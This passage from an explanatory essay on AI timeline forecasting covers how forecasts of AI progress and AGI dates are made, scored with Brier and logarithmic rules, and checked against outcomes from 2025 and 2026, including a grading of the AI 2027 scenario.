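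Lead time limits all such plans. Retraining programs and better unemployment insurance, for example, need legislation and administration that take years to put in place. According to the review, many of the preparations it proposes would not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines.

### Rehearsing the decisions

In RAND's 2024 policy exercises, advice varied with participants' definitions of AGI and the time they thought they had. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one exercise in which participants advised the president of the United States in a simulated national security meeting. They first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. Then an American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked for government support.

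Participants had to judge whether either technical claim was true before they could say how long the government had to respond, and their answers depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage favored an aggressive response that would move too fast for the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. An official who quotes an AGI date in such a meeting without defining the term may therefore start an argument about strategy because people are using different definitions.

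RAND has made these exercises a regular series. Girven, a member of the team, reported in October 2025 that it had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times in a year, to improve preparedness rather than to predict events. Later exercises have moved closer to usable plans. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) includes response playbooks that call for better biological surveillance and for monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities. In the exercises described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. Such exercises can reveal that nobody has the authority or information to act, but they provide no evidence about how likely the crisis is, because the organizers choose it.

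### Forecasts that change the outcome

An AI forecast can alter what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, and that pessimistic ones may slow it by discouraging investment. Their main example is Moore's law, which Gordon Moore himself called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every chip maker knew it would fall behind if it didn't match the predicted pace. Companies and governments then used the forecast to coordinate their plans, so it was useful partly because it influenced them.

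Publishing a warning can also make the predicted outcome less likely. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by 2030 if nobody slows AI down and a 10% chance if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown is 20% likely. The overall probability is then 50%. If publishing the forecast alarms governments enough to raise the chance of a slowdown to 40%, the overall probability falls to 40%, and the published figure, though correct beforehand, becomes too high.

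Forecasts can influence AI development, which makes them harder to judge afterwards. If a milestone predicted for 2030 hasn't arrived by then, the forecaster may have misjudged the technology, or the forecast may have persuaded people to slow development. A forecast that assumes no slowdown avoids part of this problem, but nobody can score it if a slowdown happens. An early arrival is ambiguous too, because the forecast may have attracted the investment that caused it. Forecasters can help by publishing the spending and policies they expect alongside each forecast, so that later readers can see which assumptions failed.

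This difficulty is inherent in *AI 2027*, which states that its goal is predictive accuracy but is also meant to start a conversation about steering toward better futures. If its "race" ending frightened enough people into preventing it, the forecast would look wrong even though the warning had worked.

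## Checking forecasts against what happened

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the forecaster's dates pass. In the meantime, readers can score the same forecaster's shorter-term predictions, compare the predicted pace of progress with the actual pace, and check whether each revision made the next forecast more accurate.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score that crowd platforms use, (forecast − outcome)², can also be used to check a forecaster's record. Lower scores are better. When an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 7% chance scores 0.86, and one who gave it 60% scores 0.16. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time. A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events with a 7% chance should still happen about one time in fourteen, so evaluators average scores over many questions.

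A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they rate at 70% happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Suppose half the events on a list happen. A forecaster who gives every event 50% is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Another gives 90% to half the events and 10% to the rest, and the events happen at those rates. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but scores 0.09 because they also distinguished the likely events from the unlikely ones.

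The Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% score 0.98 and 0.998. The logarithmic score, which is −ln of the probability given to the actual outcome, is 4.6 for the first and 6.9 for the second. The difference matters for early AGI dates because many forecasters give them only a few percent.

Luck also has a large effect on short records. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of 20 independent events, anywhere from 10 to 18 of them could easily happen. It takes more than 80 questions to distinguish this forecaster from one whose 70% forecasts come true only 60% of the time. Few people have answered that many questions about AI, and the questions are rarely independent.

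### Sixty years of predicted dates

The longest record consists of old predictions of human-level AI. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzed a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, of which 95 included a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the midpoint when the predictor gave a range.

Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular jokes about the field. They found little support for the joke that experts predict AI will arrive just before they die, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy. The data better fit the joke that AI is always about twenty years away. In their sample, 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar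 pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing to the predictions.

That conclusion rested on a spreadsheet mistake, which Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* with the agreement of both researchers. They had read one column as showing whether the predictor was an expert, but it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong then sorted the predictors by profession.

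| Group | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ a good deal, although the data are sparse. Profession evidently affects the dates people give, as it did in the later conference surveys, but the table doesn't show which group is right. Resemblance to failed predictions isn't strong evidence against a forecast either. Only predictions whose dates had passed could have failed by 2012, so the failed ones were bound to have fairly short waits. Some of the twenty-year predictions from the 2000s are only now reaching their dates.

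Armstrong and Sotala's more durable argument is that people become good at judging things when they quickly find out whether they were right, and someone who predicts human-level AI may never find out. They recommended breaking the problem into parts and making interim predictions.

### Early tests of surveys and tournaments

AI Impacts' 2016 survey included interim predictions of this kind for 32 milestones. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared them with what had happened so far. By then, language models had begun writing school essays, but AI still could not fold laundry. The article judged the researchers "just right" overall, meaning their predictions were neither too fast nor too slow.

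The results of the 2022 persuasion tournament were less favorable to forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have known outcomes. The table shows the average probabilities that participants gave to results AI later achieved. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

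| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, those probabilities give Brier scores of 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the specialists. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

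The specialists' lead on AI doesn't show that specialists forecast better in general, because they did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. For the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the specialists' median forecast was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, while the actual price was $7.50. Specialists were also further off on machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. In both fields they expected more of the technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

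Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both clearly beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants didn't beat either of two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favored these rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, a large gain, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule.

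### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

More recent forecasts cover the measures that timeline models use. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts from a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the start of 2025. The survey's 421 respondents were mostly junior AI professionals, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. LEAP, a standing panel of more senior experts, started later that year, and most of its experts expected slower progress.

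Most of the outcomes below for the LEAP questions come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is also on the panel.

| Measure and forecast date | Forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 88% | 80.9% |
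| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| FrontierMath, 2030 | LEAP experts | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming), end of 2030 | LEAP experts | 33% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
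| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The AI Digest respondents forecast benchmark results well, with errors in both directions. The LEAP experts consistently expected slower progress than occurred. Only 23% of them expected a FrontierMath score of 90% or more by 2030, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, and AI passed that level more than three years early. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a LiveCodeBench Pro score of at least 60% by 2030, so some panelists were much closer to the actual result than the median forecast was.

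One reason Todd gives for such errors is that he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. People who think in percentage points see almost no movement in the first case. On the log-odds scale, the two steps are 0.7 and 0.8, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.2.

The time-horizon forecast contains a more specific mistake. When LEAP's eighth survey opened on April 20, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gave the current 80% horizon as 1.5 hours. Reaching 3.4 hours by the end of December would mean doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original figure, but METR had already published much shorter doubling times for recent models. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Todd counts this as reaching what most people had expected for the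 end of the year. With more than seven months left in the year, it had passed the public's median of 3 hours but was slightly below the other two groups' medians.

The experts' next answer, a median date of 2030 for an 80% horizon of eight hours, is harder to explain. If the horizon is 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, it needs only 1.2 more doublings to reach eight. If these take until 2030, each lasts at least 29 months, about four times as long as the doublings implied for 2026. Some experts may have expected an abrupt slowdown, but it seems more likely that many answered the two questions separately. Asking panel members to reconcile their two answers would show which explanation is right.

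### Misses that came from the starting figure

A forecast can miss because the forecaster was given an outdated starting point. The AI Digest survey form put the three companies' combined revenue at $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of that year the total was around $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow by a factor of about 3.4, which would have given almost $22 billion if applied to the $6.4 billion figure. Revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8, so roughly 40% of the error came from the starting figure and the rest from underestimating growth.

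LEAP's question about AI at work had a similar problem. The organizers told panelists that generative AI assisted 2% of American work hours in November 2024. The researchers behind that figure later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%, and LEAP now uses the midpoint, 4.1%. Todd reports that most people expected 4% by the end of 2025 and that the actual share was 5.7%. The forecast was again too low on the level, but apparently too high on growth, since panelists had predicted a doubling and growth from 4.1% to 5.7% is only about 40%. The starting figure is too uncertain to tell from this question whether they understood the pace of adoption.

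### What forecasters got right

Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on gross domestic product and employment by 2026, and so far they have been right. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while". The outcome supports the view that economic effects lag well behind capabilities. It is weak evidence of forecasting skill, though, because someone who expected AI to stop improving altogether would have made the same prediction. The prediction also has no fixed threshold for what counts as a large effect.

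Public opinion moved less than the AI Digest respondents expected. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. By contrast, respondents underestimated revenue by half, according to Epoch AI's post.

The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, about what a forecaster would score by answering 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category. Forecasting these ratings requires predicting the company's decisions as well as its technology.

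### The mathematics forecasts

Forecasters' largest recorded error was about unsolved mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers who had published at leading venues. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. People had solved one of the seven Millennium problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI seems to have solved a second, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

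Respondents with a median of 2054 could still have thought a solution by 2026 was possible. If the chance of a solution were the same every year, that median would imply a chance of about 4% by September 2026, which would give a Brier score of 0.92 if the Navier–Stokes solution holds up. That is a bad score, but events given a 4% chance should occasionally happen.

Other groups made forecasts that sound similar but had different criteria.

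| Forecasters | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium one | Median of about 2054 |
| Metaculus users, late 2024 | AI solves the *next* Millennium problem | 40% |
| Metaculus users, on a question opened in October 2024 | AI, working independently, settles a Millennium problem, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median of December 2035 |
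| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves or substantially assists in solving a Millennium problem by 2040 | 60% |
| Todd | A solution by December 2027 | 7% |

The 40% in the second row, from Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, has no date attached, so it is less farsighted than it looks. It is the chance that AI will solve such a problem before human mathematicians do, and mathematicians had been slow to solve them. If people solve one every 25 years and AI's chance of solving one is the same each year, a 40% chance of AI winning corresponds to a median date of around 2050 for AI to solve one. The Metaculus users were thus no more optimistic about AI than the surveyed researchers were.

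Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is much stricter. It counts a proof only once a journal has published it, which can take years, so the question may stay open long after the mathematics is done. Its median will then look better than it would under the researchers' criteria. Someone would also have to decide whether the AI was "operating independently". Only 17 people had forecast on the question.

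LEAP's question is looser, because substantial assistance is enough. A quarter of the experts gave a probability above 81%, and another quarter gave one below 30%. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds, their median forecast of 60% scores 0.16 and Todd's 7% scores 0.86, but Todd's forecast covered a little over two years and theirs covered fifteen. At a constant yearly chance, 60% by 2040 is only about 13% by the end of 2027, which would score 0.76, close to Todd's score.

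Todd says he hadn't expected FrontierMath scores to rise so fast. He had also thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala had argued more generally that people can predict "grind", meaning progress that comes from steady work and money, much better than they can predict insight. They gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict.

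In mathematics, steady progress on measured problems quickly carried over to original work. A few people predicted this, including Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, whose July 2025 prediction the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". This doesn't show that progress will carry over as well in other fields, because a computer can check a proof more easily than anyone can check a management decision or a new theory of history.

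### Grading *AI 2027*

Forecasters can also check a detailed scenario by comparing its pace with that of real events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this for AI 2027 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. For example, the scenario had a leading AI company valued at $500 billion in June 2025, about two and a half months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication. Dividing 2.5 by 6 gives a pace of about 0.4.

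In February 2026 they put the overall pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's. Individual measures varied a great deal:

- Programming: the scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached only 74.5%.
- Revenue: OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.
- Time horizon: progress was at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times that of the curve they had published, which contained an error.
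- AI's contribution to research: this was behind, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began.

The single figure depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gave between 58% and 66%. Treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the two forecasters considered this approach a worse indicator. They published a spreadsheet of the predictions and results, so readers can try other methods.

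A preliminary analysis in July raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%. Some of the increase may come from a change in the list, because they had removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which include the slow SWE-bench result, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. Dropping old predictions is reasonable for measuring the current pace, but it makes the two grades hard to compare.

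Revenue has since risen well above the scenario's forecast. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was around $65 billion. The scenario did worse on politics. It had China consolidating its AI projects by mid-2026, which the forecasters acknowledge doesn't seem to have happened. They say their biggest error was in forecasting public attention to AI, though they suspect they chose a poor measure of it.

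The scenario follows the forecasters' most likely year, and their medians were later, so they expected reality to fall somewhat behind it. A pace below 1 therefore doesn't mean that they were overconfident. The grades show that the scenario described the general course of 2025 and early 2026 well, which few other detailed forecasts can match.

The grades are a less reliable guide to later dates. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that a constant 65% pace would put the scenario's final stage, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, between late 2027 and mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the range moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that AI's acceleration of research, one of the measures they had graded as behind the scenario, was five months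 ahead of it. This measure matters most for the scenario's later events, and it is the one forecasters know least precisely.

### Company leaders and Todd's ranking

Heads of AI companies usually make public remarks without probabilities, so most evaluators can only check whether the date was met. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026. One came true, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses included Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of it. (The fourth was the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's about the end of radiology.)

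A success rate of one in five is weak evidence that AI forecasts are generally poor, because the site picks the most prominent predictions and five is a tiny sample. Counting only hits and misses also treats early and late predictions unequally. A leader who names a date six months away is marked wrong as soon as that date passes without the event, while a researcher who names 2054 can't be marked wrong in this way for decades, even if the event comes in 2026.

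Measured by the size of their errors, the company leaders seem to have done better than the researchers. Todd found that events the leaders expected within six months took six to eighteen months, so they were wrong by a factor of three at most. The researchers' median forecast for the mathematics result was about 29 years, but it seems to have taken under two.

Todd concluded from comparisons of this kind that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most over the previous eighteen months. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and those who overestimated it were mostly company leaders. Evidence from the persuasion tournament also suggests that superforecasters underestimated progress more than experts did. That gap may have closed by spring 2026, when LEAP's superforecasters expected AI to reach longer time horizons, and to reach them sooner, than its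 experts did.

Todd also graded his own forecasts. He judged about three of the informal figures in his March 2025 article on track and three or four too slow. Of his five formal LEAP forecasts, he counts three as within his stated ranges and two as much too slow. But two of those three, a six-hour time horizon and $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies, are for the end of 2026, which hadn't arrived when he graded them. He thinks the revenue forecast may prove too high.

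The rule about company leaders is less helpful for AGI because Todd derived it from predictions about the next few months. Applying the same factor to leaders' forecasts of AGI within one to four years would give a range of one to twelve years. Longer-range predictions can also go wrong in more ways, so there is little reason to expect the factor to stay the same. Leaders' knowledge of unreleased models helps them predict the next six months much more than the next ten years.

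### Does a good record carry over to AGI?

Many of these results reflect the same progress. Models did better on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the time horizon and the unsolved problems as companies trained them on mathematics and programming. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of 0.5, then by the earlier formula for shared evidence, twenty questions provide less evidence than two independent ones. The finding that almost everyone underestimated AI is therefore close to a single observation, that the faster trend which began in 2024 continued.

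Todd's own account fits this. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether progress would stay on the faster trend or return to the slower one, so he often forecast something in between. That was sensible at the time, but whichever trend progress followed, he was bound to be wrong in the same direction on nearly every question. He turned out to be too pessimistic, and would have been too optimistic if progress had returned to the slower trend. A forecaster who had always assumed the faster trend would now have an excellent record, whether from insight or luck.

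The choice of questions also affects how accurate forecasters appear. People write questions about benchmarks because these give clear answers, but benchmarks cover the work that AI is learning fastest. The organizers of the AI Digest survey chose questions that would track a worldview like that of *AI 2027*. Forecasters might have proved too optimistic in a survey about robots, hospital paperwork or court cases.

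Many graders are also judging their own forecasts or those of their friends. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and then used the grade as evidence for its next forecast. It also helped to write up the AI Digest results. When Metaculus's combined forecasts were said to be near chance on yes-or-no AI questions, Metaculus argued that the claim relied on a small subset of questions. Its own study of its AI questions found that the combined forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. These grades may still be right, but each grader had to decide which predictions to include and how to treat vague ones. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. By the same principle, outsiders would choose the questions and the scoring method before the results are known.

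Even a perfect record of near-term forecasts might not show who is right about AGI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. If both groups predicted the results equally well, the results give no reason to switch from one view to the other. Epoch AI's post gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades. Their crucial disagreement is about how much a high benchmark score means for real work.

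In the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of long-run catastrophic risks, including those from AI. The most accurate quarter of participants had no distinctive opinion for others to adopt. This is only indirect evidence about forecasts of AGI dates, because it concerns risks by 2100 and most of the questions weren't about AI.

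Near-term errors carry over to a long-term forecast when the forecaster calculated the distant date from the quantity that turned out wrong. Someone who assumed that the time horizon doubles every seven months should move their date earlier after seeing it double every four. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 because physical experiments are slow or companies reorganize slowly has learned much less from a mathematics score. When forecasters publish their reasons, readers can tell these cases apart.

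### The record of each method

Extending a measured trend has the strongest forecasting record. In the persuasion tournament, neither any individual nor the group median clearly beat this simple rule, and in 2025 and 2026 the people who trusted the recent trend did best. But the method can be tested only on quantities that someone already measures, and no result so far shows which value of any of these quantities corresponds to AGI.

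Researchers' survey forecasts have been about right for a broad list of tasks over seven years, but their forecasts about mathematics proved badly wrong in less than two years. Their forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive are almost untested. The 2023 survey put the chance of it arriving by 2027 at 10%, which is compatible with it arriving by then or not.

The record of tournaments and panels supports using the median of many people's forecasts. Superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress up to 2025 more often than specialists did, so the record doesn't support relying on them for AI, at least over that period. LEAP is best designed to show whether forecasters improve, because it surveys the same people repeatedly. Improvement was hard to see by its eighth survey, because the median expert's time-horizon forecast still implied growth at the old pace.

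The mathematical models have had few tests and haven't done well. The growth rates in Cotra's report were close for spending and hardware but far off for algorithms. Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that its creators inferred from METR's findings three months later. These failures are useful because modelers can trace them to a particular input and correct it, which isn't possible when an expert gives a wrong date from intuition.

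*AI 2027* shows that a scenario can describe the next year or so well, but its two endings and the decisions that separate them remain untested. Nobody has published one of Gruetzemacher's maps built from real forecasts and compared it with events, so the holistic framework as a whole is also untested. The tournament medians support the general idea of combining forecasts, but they combined answers to the same question, while the framework combines surveys, trends and scenarios that answer different questions.

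The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%. Their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83 if he does, but both will be below 0.01 if he doesn't, which would hardly distinguish the two groups.
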